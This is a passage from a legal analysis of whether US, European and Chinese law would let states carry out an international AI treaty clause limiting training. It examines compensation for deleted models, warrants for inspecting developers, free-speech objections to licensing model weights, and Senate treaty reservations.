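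A limit on future training would rarely require compensation, since a developer could use its chips for smaller models or other work. An order to delete an existing model would be a harder case because the developer would lose the model entirely. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld Maryland's ban on possessing rapid-fire gun devices, even though the state did not compensate owners, because the state had not taken the devices for itself. A developer would answer that it had built its model lawfully and at great expense. Congress could reduce the risk of having to pay compensation by licensing existing models on condition that their owners secure them.

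The government might also owe compensation for trade secrets that an inspector revealed, because the Supreme Court recognised such secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Congress's chemical weapons statute lets companies sue the United States if an international inspector's actions take their property or unlawfully reveal confidential information. An AI statute could include the same provision, but compensation would not recover stolen model weights.

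### Warrants for inspecting private sites

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing business refused to admit a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, but made inspection warrants fairly easy to get. An inspector can get one without evidence of a violation if the agency chose the site under a neutral plan, for example by taking each business in turn.

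Courts make an exception to the warrant requirement for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, whose owners cannot expect much privacy from inspectors. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend the exception to hotels. AI development has been regulated for a much shorter time than hotels have, so Congress should assume that inspectors would need a warrant whenever a developer refused to admit them.

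The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a tested approach to inspections. It allows routine visits to declared plants and "challenge" inspections, which one party can request if it suspects another of cheating. Under the rules for challenge inspections, a government can consider constitutional limits on searches when it grants access. The Congressional Research Service reports that protecting American companies during inspections was a main concern in the Senate and led to the compromises needed to pass the implementing statute.

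The Senate required the government to get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection if the owner objected. For a challenge inspection, it required a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, meaning specific grounds to suspect a violation. It also prohibited inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories. The equivalent rule in an AI treaty would let inspectors examine model weights on the developer's premises but not take copies abroad.

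The requirement of probable cause could weaken an AI treaty. If the only evidence was a foreign intelligence report that its source refused to share, a judge might deny the warrant, and the United States would have to explain the delay to the other parties. Access would be easier at licensed sites, because the government could make consent to routine inspections a condition of the licence. Courts limit the conditions that governments can attach to licences, but this one would be closely related to the licence's purpose.

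### Limits in Europe

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression, and companies can rely on it. The convention permits restrictions more readily than American law does. A government may restrict expression by law if the restriction is proportionate and necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as national security or preventing crime. Article 10 also allows states to license broadcasters and cinemas. If judges decided that model weights were a form of expression, a licensing requirement with clear criteria and a right of appeal would have a good chance of being upheld.

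The convention's first protocol protects property but lets states control its use in the general interest. After Britain banned most handguns in 1997, a firearms distributor complained that it had lost its business. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint in 2000 without a full hearing, accepting that the ban served public safety. The British government had paid owners for the guns they surrendered, which made the ban easier to defend. Losing such a case in Britain would also have milder consequences, because under the Human Rights Act 1998 judges can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the convention but cannot strike it down.

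In *Kadi* (2008), the European Union's Court of Justice reached a conclusion similar to *Reid*, holding that an international obligation could not override the basic principles of EU law, including fundamental rights. In 2001, a UN Security Council committee had listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets to carry out the decision. Kadi had no opportunity to learn the evidence or answer it. The court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, but gave the EU three months to correct the procedure. In 2013, it upheld the annulment of a second freeze because the EU had not substantiated the allegations.

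*Kadi* would matter most if a treaty body could make decisions about particular companies. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, for example, an American or Chinese inspector could refuse a medium-sized training run. If the EU enforced that refusal against a French developer without giving reasons, the Court of Justice would probably annul the EU measure. The licensing system would remain, but the EU would need enough information from the treaty body to defend each decision.

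Chinese courts cannot strike down national legislation on constitutional grounds, so a developer in China would have no comparable defence against a licensing law.

### Which objections could void clause A

In the United States, only the free-speech objection seems able to void an important part of clause A, and even that would probably leave the limit on training in place.

| Objection in an American court | Likely effect on a statute that carries out clause A |
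|---|---|
| The treaty power does not cover domestic training | Little, because Congress can use its commerce power |
| A state law protects computing | None, because federal law prevails |
| Weights are protected speech | Could void the rule on holding published weights, or a ban on publishing them |
| Licensing is a prior restraint | Could void a system without clear criteria, deadlines and appeals, which Congress could then add |
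| The law takes property | Compensation in some cases, mainly if the government takes weights or equipment |
| Inspections are unreasonable searches | Warrants when a developer refuses entry |

If a court struck down the rule on holding weights, the United States would still be bound by its treaty obligations to the other parties. The Senate can guard against this with a reservation. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires parties to prohibit propaganda for war, but the Senate approved it on condition that the United States would not have to restrict free speech. Another reservation to the same treaty, mentioned by Dodge, preserved the death penalty for juveniles.

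A broader reservation could exempt the United States from any obligation that conflicts with its Constitution. The United States attached such a reservation to the Genocide Convention, and several European governments, including Britain and the Netherlands, objected. Other parties to an AI treaty would have a similar complaint. They could not know how much of clause A the United States had accepted, because no court has yet ruled on whether the First Amendment protects model weights.
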